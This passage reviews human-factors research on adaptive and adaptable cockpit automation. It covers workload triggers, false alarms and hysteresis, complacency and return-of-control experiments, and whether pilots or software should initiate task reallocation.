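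A pilot can be fully engaged and still fly well, so engagement does not necessarily indicate overload. In an experiment published in 2007, Glenn Wilson and Chris Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory targeted overload directly by training a neural network to recognise high workload from an operator's bodily signals. They used the network to trigger help during a simulated mission with uninhabited aircraft. The operators performed better with the help, but they worked at a console, where electrodes are easier to use than in an aircraft making hard turns.

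### AdaptiveCoPilot: changing the advice instead of the task

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses brain sensing in a virtual Black Hawk cockpit. Pilots wore a headset and sensors that shone near-infrared light into the forehead to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software used the readings to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

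Microsoft's language model PHI-3 then chose how to present the next step of a preflight checklist. It could use text, speech, a ghostly hand pointing at the right control, or some combination, and could vary the amount of detail. An overloaded pilot would get mainly the hand and only essential instructions, while an underloaded one would get more explanation. The pilot still carried out every step, so the system adapts its guidance but does not move tasks between pilot and machine.

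Eight licensed pilots, one of whom flew Black Hawks, worked through nine procedures under each of three conditions: the checklist with error alerts, guidance in a randomly chosen form, and guidance adapted to their brain signals.

| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with the checklist | Adaptive guidance compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the optimal state | More often | More often |
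| Attention in the optimal state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception in the optimal state | More often | Less often |
| Errors | More | No significant difference |
| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the differences were not statistically significant. More troubling, pilots made roughly two-thirds as many errors with the checklist as with adaptive guidance, perhaps because guidance made them complacent, as Wen and colleagues suggest. Several pilots praised the adaptive system in interviews. But the brain-based classifier supplied both the trigger and the main evidence of benefit, and a more "optimal" brain state did not bring better work on the checklist. An experiment with eight pilots is too small to establish whether adaptive guidance helps.

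### How a good detector causes bad switches

Suppose a detector of overload is right 95 per cent of the time, which would be very good for a cockpit. It takes a reading every five seconds on a one-hour flight, or 720 readings. The pilot is overloaded for six minutes in total, which covers 72 of them. (All the numbers in this illustration are invented.)

During the overload, the detector correctly raises an alarm on about 68 of its 72 readings. During the other 54 minutes it takes 648 readings, and about 32 of them (5 per cent) are false alarms. Roughly one alarm in three is therefore false, because the pilot spends far more time coping than overloaded.

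Few pilots would leave the software switched on if it acted on every reading. It would take over a task needlessly about 31 times in the hour, usually giving it back five seconds later, and would return the task in the middle of a real overload three or four times.

One remedy is a delay. The software might wait for three overload readings in a row before it takes over. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are scattered or come in runs:

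| Rule for taking over | Needless takeovers if errors are scattered | Needless takeovers if half of all false alarms lead straight to another |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every overload reading | 31 an hour | 16 an hour |
| Wait for three in a row | 1 in 13 hours | 4 an hour |

In practice, errors are likely to come in runs, because a loose electrode stays loose and consecutive readings often share data. In Freeman's experiment the index was an average over 40 seconds, updated every two seconds, so neighbouring values shared most of their data. Three consecutive readings from such a detector are therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones.

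The delay is also too long for some emergencies, which need a critical-event trigger. The third reading comes ten seconds after the first, but the jet in the earlier example, at 500 feet with its nose five degrees low, would hit the ground in about seven seconds.

Another remedy is to use two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. Suppose the detector scores workload from 0 to 100, and successive scores are 68, 72, 69, 73, 67, 71 and 66. With a single threshold of 70, the task switches between crew and software six times. If the software takes over when the score rises above 70 but returns the task only when it falls below 55, the task switches once.

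### When help hides the need for help

Augmented cognition systems use bodily signals to detect when a person needs help. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, pointed out that help changes the demands on the person, so the signals no longer reflect the full difficulty of the situation. Even if the software detects the person's state perfectly, it may then hand back a task that the person still cannot manage.

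For example, on the same invented score, flying low adds 30 points to the pilot's workload, watching for threats adds 35 and the radio adds 15, for a total of 80. That is above 70, so the software takes over the flying and the score drops to 50. Since 50 is below 55, the software gives the flying back and the score returns to 80. The cycle then repeats, although the mission is as hard as before.

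A delay only postpones this mistake by a few seconds. Two thresholds prevent it only if they are far enough apart. Returning the flying adds 30 points, so the score must first fall to 40 or less to keep the total within 70. In general, the gap between the thresholds must be at least as large as the load the returning task adds.

That load varies during the flight. Holding a course at 20,000 feet might add 10 points, while following a valley at night might add 40. The software therefore needs information about both the task and the pilot. Miller and Dorneich recommended an explicit model of the tasks under way, which the associate programmes already used. Such a model would also show when a high reading is normal, since some tasks ought to make a pilot think hard. Miller and Dorneich also wanted the pilot to be able to authorise changes, be notified of them and reverse them quickly.

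### What later research tested

The US Army's review shows that little of this research has reached a cockpit. Vogl and colleagues started from 2,555 records and kept only 13 papers, several of which would not meet a strict definition of adaptive automation.

Going by the review's summaries, only one of the 13 studies involved automating tasks in an aircraft cockpit. The Cockpit Automation Procedures System, from 2020, can carry out procedures at four levels, from manual control to full autonomy, and is meant to help mainly in abnormal situations and emergencies. Another experiment compared levels of automation in a simulated lunar lander and found that people detected failures better when failures were more frequent, regardless of the level of automation.

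The experiment closest to the Navy's idea involved air traffic controllers. In 2016 Pietro Aricò and colleagues used EEG to estimate controllers' workload and switched on automation when it was high, which improved performance and reduced workload. This is better evidence for a brain-based trigger than the NASA experiments, but controllers sit still at a desk and do not fly aircraft.

Most of the other papers dealt with displays, checklists, alerts or ways of detecting a person's mental state. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless first recommend that automation should reallocate tasks according to real-time measurements of workload, fatigue and situation awareness. They based this recommendation on five of the 13 papers, which covered air traffic control, missed alarms, the assessment of computer users, pilot training and head-up displays. None of the five involved moving a task between a pilot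 and a machine in a cockpit.

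## Returning control to the pilot: experiments on out-of-the-loop performance

Most of the triggers that the Navy studied take work away from a busy pilot. Returning control instead gives the pilot a task for a while so that they follow it more closely once the automation resumes. This should help if watching automation makes people worse at catching its failures, but how much it helps depends on why they miss them.

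### Lost attention, lost awareness and lost skill

Suppose the software monitoring a jet's engines fails to report falling oil pressure. The pilot may not have looked at the gauge for ten minutes (a loss of attention), or may see the reading but not realise what it means after ceasing to follow the engine's behaviour (a loss of situation awareness). A pilot who understands the fault may still handle it clumsily for lack of practice (a loss of skill). Ten minutes of monitoring the gauges manually would probably get the pilot looking at them again and might improve understanding, but it would do little for a skill that had faded over months.

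In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. But operators who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it, and abnormal conditions demand the most skill.

Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were rusty but mostly sound. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

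Losing situation awareness can slow people down even in a task they know how to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. They had taken in the basic data but understood less of what it meant. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

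### Watching four engine gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the attention of 40 volunteers, who did the tracking and fuel tasks from NASA's task battery by hand while software monitored four engine gauges.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the main version of the experiment, which had 24 volunteers. A pointer left its normal range 16 times in every ten minutes. The software corrected most of these malfunctions, and the volunteer had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. For some volunteers, the software corrected the same number in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

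People detected over 75 per cent of malfunctions when they worked by hand. When they backed up software of constant reliability, they detected only about 32 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, and the drop appeared after about 20 minutes. When the software's reliability alternated, they detected more than 80 per cent after the first 40 minutes. People whose software missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes were no more alert than those whose software missed two.

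The researchers called the effect complacency. They explained it with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same way form a fixed view of it and stop questioning that view. Software whose reliability keeps changing gives them less chance to form a fixed view. At the end of the experiment, the software stopped working for 20 minutes. People used to constant reliability then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people used to changing reliability.

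A second experiment helps to identify the cause. When the gauges were the only task, people detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They could therefore monitor automation, at least for a couple of hours, but did it badly when two manual tasks competed for their attention. This is a different problem from the boredom that Fitts's group had worried about. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had also seen tasks compete in a baseline test with eight people, whose performance on each task fell as the researchers added others.

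Poor detection of failures also does not mean that the automation made things worse overall. The rates above give a rough total for each arrangement:

| Who monitors the gauges | Software corrects | Person catches | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Person and constant software, less reliable | 9 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Person and constant software, more reliable | 14 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
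| Person and alternating software (average) | 11.5 | 3.6 | 15.1 |

A person and the less reliable software together did slightly worse than a person alone. The pair did clearly better than a person alone when the software was more reliable, even though the person missed two-thirds of its failures.

In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey argued for judging person and machine together. They had 52 engineering students monitor gauges with an alarm that missed between one and five of every 16 malfunctions, and 13 others monitor them without an alarm. Students with the least reliable alarm detected 75 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 51 per cent for those with the most reliable alarm. This looks like complacency, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because the most reliable alarm missed only 39 malfunctions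 across all 13 people who used it. Every group with an alarm did better overall than the group without one.

Eye tracking showed that students with reliable alarms spent less time looking at the gauges and more at the tracking task. Those with the worst alarm looked at the gauges about as much as those with no alarm. Looking less often at something that rarely goes wrong is sensible when other tasks need attention, so "complacency" is a loaded word for some of this behaviour. A designer who forced people to check the gauges more often would have to accept worse tracking.

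### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested return of control with much the same tasks. Volunteers did three 30-minute sessions of manual tracking and fuel management beside the automated engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes with the automation, the researchers treated three groups differently:

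- One group took over the gauges for ten minutes, whatever their performance. The researchers called this rule model-based, because it relied on a prediction that people would be monitoring poorly by then.
- Another group took over the gauges only if they had been detecting too few of the automation's failures. Morrison's 1993 collection of Navy papers, which includes an early account of the experiment with 18 non-pilots, gives the criterion as 57 per cent.
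- The control group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

Before the change, all three groups detected about 35 per cent of the automation's failures. Afterwards, the two groups that had been given back control detected about 62 per cent. In the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, they detected about 60 per cent, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the control group. The gap narrowed over the remaining half hour.

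This is a large effect for ten minutes of work, and the control group shows that it did not come from practice alone. But the experiment is weak evidence about which of the two rules is better, because the two groups probably had nearly the same experience. People were detecting about 35 per cent on average and the criterion was 57 per cent, so most of the second group probably took over the gauges too.

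The experiment also doesn't establish why performance improved. During the manual period, people had to deal with every malfunction instead of only the ones the software missed. This may have renewed their understanding of the gauges, or just reminded them that gauges can go wrong. The control group had no comparable interruption, so the change of routine alone might explain part of the gain. A better test would add a group that took a break and another that watched the malfunctions without correcting them.

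A related Navy experiment shows more clearly how quickly the gain fades. Volunteers worked with one task automated for 40 minutes, did everything by hand for ten, and then had the automation back for another 40. Morrison reports that the manual period restored detection to about its starting level, but detection then declined at essentially the same rate as before. If that pattern held in flight, a pilot would need ten minutes of manual work after every 40 minutes of automation, for a total of 40 minutes on a four-hour flight.

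Returning control repeatedly seems to work. In another experiment from Morrison's collection, non-pilots took back control of the gauges twice, 20 minutes apart, and detected more failures after each return than they had at the start. The researchers suggested that such a schedule might prevent poor monitoring indefinitely, but their experiment lasted about two hours, which is far too short to show this. A further Navy experiment, only partly analysed in 1993, also found that the gain lasted for several ten-minute periods.

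Experienced pilots showed the same pattern in a milder form. In one comparison, eight pilots detected about 70 per cent of malfunctions when they did the task themselves and about 55 per cent of the automation's failures when they backed it up, a fall of about 15 percentage points, compared with more than 40 for the volunteers in the 1993 experiment. Pilots who took over the gauges for ten minutes afterwards detected significantly more failures than pilots who did not. Between 1998 and 2001, a NASA-funded project tested instrument-rated pilots in a light-aircraft simulator and found benefits from matching automation to their workload. This supports adaptive automation more generally, but matching automation to workload is a different method from giving pilots a task to keep them alert.

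### Moving a task every ten minutes

Switching automation on and off more often might keep people from drifting far out of the loop, but each change could disrupt their work. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested a short cycle on 24 non-pilots. In each of four half-hour sessions, volunteers did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten and then did everything by hand again. One group of six had no automation and instead did an unrelated task in the middle period.

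Automating one task improved performance on the others:

| Measure | All tasks manual | Another task automated | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 124.3 | 104.5 | 16% |
| Time to respond to a malfunction | 3.57 seconds | 2.89 seconds | 19% |
| Malfunctions detected | 86.5% | 93.2% | 8% |
| Error in fuel level | 403.1 | 373.1 | 7% |

The benefits were statistically reliable only in the first session. With practice, the volunteers improved at doing everything by hand but hardly improved at working with the automation. The researchers suspected this was because they had trained the volunteers only on the manual tasks.

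The volunteers showed no loss of skill when they took the automated task back. Averaged across the measures, they did about 4 per cent better after the automated period than before it, a difference too small to be reliable. Practice from the earlier manual period could have hidden a small loss in the later one, but the group without automation showed no difference either.

These results cover gaps of ten minutes, which is far too short to test whether skills fade in the way that worried Bainbridge. Earlier research on fixed automation had mixed results even over short periods. Wickens and Kessel found in 1981 that people were worse at noticing a change in how a tracking task behaved if automation had been doing the tracking. In 1989, Kibbe and Wilson found that automation did not affect how well people remembered information from a threat display.

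The volunteers also had to watch the automated task for small irregularities and report them later. They reported 50 per cent of those in tracking, 40 per cent in the gauges and 25 per cent in fuel management. The researchers thought some irregularities were simply easier to see. But Morrison found a similar pattern across the Navy's studies and concluded that people supervise tasks poorly when the meaning of a reading depends on what happened before. An open fuel pump, for example, may be right or wrong depending on the levels in the tanks. A pilot who checks such a task only occasionally will miss much more than one who occasionally checks a warning light.

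Even shorter cycles may harm performance. In another Navy experiment, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control three to ten times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse with more switches. In half the sessions the volunteers chose when to automate, so those who were struggling may have switched more often. The result is still a reason to be cautious about a sensitive trigger that moves tasks every few minutes.

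### Does more automation make failures worse?

Returning control to the pilot is based on the assumption that people recover badly from a failure when a machine has been doing the whole task. Designers might avoid the problem by automating only part of the task. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested this with 30 people on a computer control task. Having the computer carry out actions helped most while the automation worked, but people then recovered less well when it failed. Having the computer choose between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness. The part of the task that a designer automates can therefore matter as much as the amount.

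*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. Greater automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. These drawbacks increased most clearly when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the earlier missile example, this is the step from software that identifies a missile to software that also selects flares.

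Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged this trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They studied professional nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted drawbacks of higher automation. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, professional operators have long training, written procedures and colleagues who can notice what they miss. A trade-off found with students at a desktop task may therefore be much weaker, or absent, in professional work.

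The challenge is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as large in pilots as in the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that pilots are unaffected. Experiments with professional crews are expensive and usually small, so they can miss a real effect. Nuclear operators often have minutes to work out what has happened, while the pilot of a low-flying jet may have a few seconds. A single-seat fighter has no second crew member to catch a mistake. The milder loss among the Navy's eight pilots suggests that expertise reduces the problem without removing it.

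### From the computer task to the cockpit

The Navy's researchers chose their tasks for experimental control more than for realism. They wanted inexpensive software that both pilots and non-pilots could use, and the main experiments tested mostly students and other young adults. The volunteers had practised for only minutes and knew that nothing would happen to them if they missed an engine failure.

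The rate of failures is a bigger problem. The software in the 1993 experiment missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, and no air force would accept an engine monitor that bad. Rarer failures might make people even less watchful and return of control less effective. Volunteers who took over the gauges soon had malfunctions to correct, and the gain may have come from this reminder that gauges fail. A pilot who monitored healthy engines for ten minutes would usually see nothing go wrong, and so would get no reminder.

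Returning control can also lower detection while the person is doing the task. The rates from the 1993 and 1996 experiments allow a rough estimate. It assumes 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, a person who detects 75 per cent of them when doing the task by hand, and a rise from 35 to 62 per cent in the detection of the software's failures. It also assumes, generously, that this rise lasts 40 minutes without fading.

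| Malfunctions detected | Software catches 14 of 16 | Software catches 9 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| In ten minutes with the software and an inattentive person | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| In ten minutes by hand | 12 | 12 |
| Change during the manual period | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| Extra detections in the next 40 minutes | +2.2 | +7.6 |
| Overall change | −0.5 | +8.1 |

On these figures, returning the task to the person is worthwhile with poor software but slightly harmful with good software, because the person misses more malfunctions by hand than the software would have. If the person detected 90 per cent of malfunctions by hand, returning the task would be worthwhile in both cases. But aircraft software is usually far more reliable than either version here, which makes the manual period harder to justify on detection alone.

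A simple fix is to leave the software running as a backup while the pilot does the task. It would correct anything the pilot missed, much as Fitts's group wanted machines to monitor people. But the pilot might learn to rely on the backup, so this would need its own experiment.

Manual periods also take attention from other tasks. In the Navy's short-cycle experiment, average tracking error was about 19 per cent higher when people did all three tasks than when the software did one of the other two. Practice reduced the difference, but a pilot flying low or evading a missile can tolerate little extra error. A system that returned the engine gauges to the pilot on a fixed 40-minute schedule would sometimes do so during an attack. At a minimum, the system would need to postpone the return when the aircraft is under threat or close to the ground, and let the pilot refuse it.

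Measuring the pilot's performance does not remove this danger. The 1996 rule gave the gauge task to people who were monitoring the gauges badly, whereas a workload trigger takes work away. If a pilot misses three warnings in a row, the right response depends on whether the pilot is idle or overloaded. A system that uses both rules would need more than the detection rate to tell which.

### Other ways to keep pilots alert

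The 1993 software, whose reliability alternated, kept people more alert than a single return of control did. Designers would not make aircraft automation unreliable on purpose, but instructors can make it fail in a simulator. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this kind of training on a simulated industrial process. People who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

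Designers can also leave the pilot part of the task all the time. The Navy tested this by having the software respond to some engine malfunctions and the volunteer to others. According to Morrison, sharing the gauges this way raised workload and left people with relatively poor awareness of how the automation was doing. Volunteers had to detect each malfunction and decide whether it was theirs to correct, which is more complicated than handling every malfunction themselves. The researchers had expected sharing to work better for fuel management, where people need to keep track of the tanks' changing state.

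Better displays might make it easier for pilots to take back control. In 1992, Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez of the Naval Research Laboratory compared cockpit interfaces. People had less trouble resuming manual control when they could act directly on objects on the screen than when they had to translate their intentions into a more complex set of commands.

For a fighter, training with failures is the easiest of these remedies to adopt. It happens on the ground, so it cannot distract a pilot in combat, and it can include rare failures that ten minutes of manual control would almost never produce. It also lets pilots practise recovering from failures, not just detecting them. Returning control to the pilot is better suited to long, quiet flights, such as transport or patrol, where pilots have spare attention and the system can postpone the return without much harm.

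## Who should decide the change: adaptive and adaptable automation compared

In the 1996 experiment on return of control, volunteers monitored better after ten minutes of manual work, but they did not choose when to do it. A pilot might dislike such a system because a fixed division of work is easier to learn, or might accept a changing division but want to decide when it changes. Evidence that a changing allocation works better than a fixed one is therefore not a reason to let software start the change.

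### Does a changing allocation beat a fixed one?

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared manual, static and adaptive conditions. Sixteen young adults each supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They identified targets, steered the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and tried to notice when an icon moved on a map. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then.

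| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Overall workload (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition was significantly better than the static one on icon movements and workload, but not on the questions. This is weaker evidence for adapting to the individual than it may seem, because in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions people received the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. The software stayed off in the other four.

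Those four missions could account for less than half of adaptive automation's advantage. Even if people had noticed every icon movement in them and matched the static average in the rest, the adaptive average would have been about 46.5 per cent, not 57.8. The remainder may be due to chance, since each half of a mission had only a few icon movements to notice. The "static" automation also switched on in mid-mission, so the experiment compared a change made at a set time with one triggered by performance.

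The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested that comparison more directly. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of experiments in which people supervised several simulated drones. Software raised or lowered the automation of an image-analysis task according to how well they were doing. In two experiments, this improved performance compared with a fixed level. In the first of these, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, which left people at high levels of automation, where complacency is more likely. The researchers therefore made it easier for the level to fall in the second.

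In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues then tested whether any change in the level of automation would have helped, simply by keeping people attentive. The level changed in response to performance for one group and at set times for the other. With 24 people in total, they found no significant difference between the groups. Groups that small could hide a real difference, and the performance group also had more changes. The researchers recommended a yoked design, in which each person in the timed group gets exactly the changes that a partner in the performance group triggered. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that changing the level helps is stronger than the evidence that measuring the operator helps.

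Changing levels can also hurt performance. In other experiments in the series, people first assigned tasks to the drones and then planned their routes. They performed better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The researchers suspected that people lost track of what the software was doing. An adaptive system can create this mismatch by raising the level of one task.

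The level of automation may matter as much as the timing of changes. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both in a simulated control task, with the computer switching between manual and automated control on a schedule. The level mainly determined performance and situation awareness, while the length of the automated periods mainly determined workload. Combining the best level with the best schedule did not produce the best result, so a designer cannot choose them separately.

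*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled industry-relevant experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Switching triggered by performance carried risks when it was opaque or badly timed, and trust was healthier when people could quickly override it.

### The case for leaving the choice to the crew

A crew that starts every change knows when each one happens. When software starts the changes, the crew has to predict what the software will do, which becomes harder as the trigger gets more sophisticated. Inagaki imagines a trigger that distinguishes between two nearly identical conditions. A pilot who mistakes one for the other will expect the wrong behaviour, even though the software is working correctly.

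Conflicts between pilots and ordinary automation have caused fatal crashes. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilot kept trying to descend without properly cancelling the mode, while the autopilot kept commanding a climb. Their opposing control inputs increased, and the aircraft crashed. Software that can transfer control between the pilot and the automation creates more opportunities for such conflicts.

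The software may also be wrong. As Inagaki points out, crew members who cannot rely on it to allocate tasks have to monitor those choices on top of their other work. A commander can also hardly answer for a handover that nobody on the crew chose or noticed. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) take this position about AI in general and would leave goals and critical decisions to people however capable the software becomes.

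The usual objection to adaptable automation is that a busy crew has no time to give instructions. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes making instructions quicker by borrowing the playbook of a sports team. A captain calls a play by name, and each player already knows what to do. For this to work, the operator and the software need a shared model that breaks the task into smaller and smaller parts.

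Suppose a crew with two drones has a play called "search the valley", which consists of choosing a drone, planning a route, flying it, pointing the camera and reporting what it sees. A busy crew calls the play and leaves all of these steps to the software. With a little more time, the crew adds "stay north of the river", and with several minutes to spare it draws the route itself. The crew can therefore put more or less effort into delegating, depending on how much time it has.

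The Air Force built a prototype along these lines called FLEX-IT. Operators could fly a drone with stick and throttle, call a play by voice, or use methods in between. One of these, nicknamed the "noodle", let the operator set the path ahead by bending a line on the map. According to Ruff and Calhoun, people usually finished a path in under a minute. The researchers estimated that this would save 90 per cent of the attention needed to fly it manually. Nineteen drone operators thought FLEX-IT was promising. But the evidence for these benefits is opinions and an estimate, and the trials did not compare plays with automation that changes by itself.

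Giving people a choice does not always help them. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information an automated system showed about itself. The operators used the automation no more accurately than with a fixed setting. This choice was about information, not tasks, but the result is a reason to test the benefits of delegation instead of assuming them.

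### The case for letting the machine start the change

Deciding how to divide tasks with automation takes effort. Rouse (1988, quoted by Inagaki) argued that a person with enough attention left to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. The playbook weakens this argument because calling a play takes a second or two, but the pilot still has to notice the overload and remember that a play exists.

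Two laboratory experiments that Inagaki describes support Rouse. In 1993 Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that tired people were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. The following year Harris and colleagues found that letting people decide when to switch it on could be less beneficial when workload rose abruptly or unexpectedly, as it does in combat, which also causes fatigue.

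Asking for permission also takes time. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki used a computer model in 2001 to compare levels of automation for a nuclear plant emergency. The procedure finished soonest on average when the software acted unless the operator vetoed it. Workload was lowest when the software acted first and told the operator afterwards. Waiting for approval was not the best option on either measure. The operators were simulated, however, and a model of workload cannot show how a real person feels about being overruled.

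### An engine failure near the decision speed

Some decisions leave almost no time for the system to ask the pilot. Suppose an airliner is accelerating down the runway when an engine-failure alert comes on. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to stop.

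Inagaki analysed mathematically whether the pilot or the automation should decide how to respond to an engine-failure alert. The alert can be false, but the pilot can also hesitate or mistake a burst tyre or a bird strike for an engine failure. The decision should go to whichever would cause the smaller loss through wrong or late decisions, averaged over many such alerts.

The answer can change within a single takeoff, as an invented example shows. In it, 10 per cent of alerts are false, and the computer stops the aircraft at every alert below V1. The pilot recognises four out of five false alerts and continues the takeoff. An unnecessary stop has a harm score of 1 at low speed and 5 near V1, where stopping is more dangerous. Braking after V1, with too little runway left, has a score of 100.

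The aircraft gains 4 knots every second. A pilot alerted at 40 knots below V1 has ten seconds to respond before the aircraft reaches V1, and is never late. When the alert comes at 4 knots below V1, the pilot has one second, and in 5 per cent of these alerts hesitates and then brakes too late.

| Speed when the alert comes on | Expected cost if the computer decides | Expected cost if the pilot decides |
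|---|---|---|
| 40 knots below V1 | 10% × 1 = 0.1 | 2% × 1 = 0.02 |
| 4 knots below V1 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 | 2% × 5 + 5% × 100 = 5.1 |

The pilot is the better choice early in the takeoff, because judgement prevents needless stops, but the computer is better near V1 because it brakes without delay. The pilot would do better there only if he or she braked late in fewer than one alert in 250.

Inagaki's general result has the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

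Better displays help, but they may not be enough. The words "engine failure" mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret them under pressure. Inagaki suggested displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. But in a 1999 experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with an improved display alone than when authority could move between person and computer.

This is a strong argument for machine initiative when a decision takes a second or two and follows a clear rule. It is much weaker when the decision can wait for the crew's answer, such as whether software should handle the radio for the next ten minutes. Even when the machine initiates the change, crews can have a say by agreeing to a rule before they fly. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for example, let helicopter crews approve allocations in advance.

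### Experiments that compared the two

Early results were mixed. In contrast to the experiments on fatigue and sudden workload, Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate a tracking task. Two years later, Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation.

Nathan Bailey, Mark Scerbo and colleagues compared the two approaches more fully in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation* (2006). Participants did a version of the tracking, gauge and fuel tasks. In one experiment, an EEG signal switched the tracking between manual and automatic, as in the earlier NASA work. In the other, participants switched it themselves. Those with the EEG system reported lower workload and were more aware of the gauge readings.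 This fits Rouse's argument that choosing is work, although the two groups were in separate experiments.

Jürgen Sauer and colleagues found almost the reverse for workload in *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress* (2012). They trained 36 people on a simulated industrial process and tested them for four hours, partly in loud noise. The automation changed in response to events for some participants and in response to their performance for others, while the rest controlled it themselves. No method clearly produced better performance. But people whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the others. Those who controlled the automation were more confident and managed the system more actively.

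A third comparison, by Kidwell and colleagues, also dates from 2012 and used the Air Force's drone simulation. Participants flew some trials in which their performance triggered changes in automation, and others in which they set the automation level of the image-analysis task themselves. As Ruff and Calhoun report, participants were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere when they set the level, perhaps because choosing kept them involved. They were also slightly slower at analysing the images, probably because choosing took time.

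Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level of automation, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people preferred software that acted only with their consent. With adaptable automation, two crews flying the same aircraft on the same mission may therefore divide the work between themselves and the software quite differently.

Bailey's volunteers were more aware when software made the switch, whereas Kidwell's were more aware when they made it themselves. The experiments used different tasks, triggers and measures of awareness, so their results are hard to reconcile. All of them found that choosing takes effort, and none found a large performance advantage for either arrangement. For decisions that can wait, predictability and responsibility are therefore the better reasons for choosing between the two, and both favour letting the crew decide.

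### Software that suggests and people who decide

The machine can also detect the need for a change and leave the decision to a person. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 40 novices on a simulated air traffic control task. When their performance on a second task indicated high or low workload, the computer either suggested a change of allocation or imposed one. During automated periods, people performed significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation rather than imposed it. Clamann had expected the extra work of answering suggestions to harm performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this.

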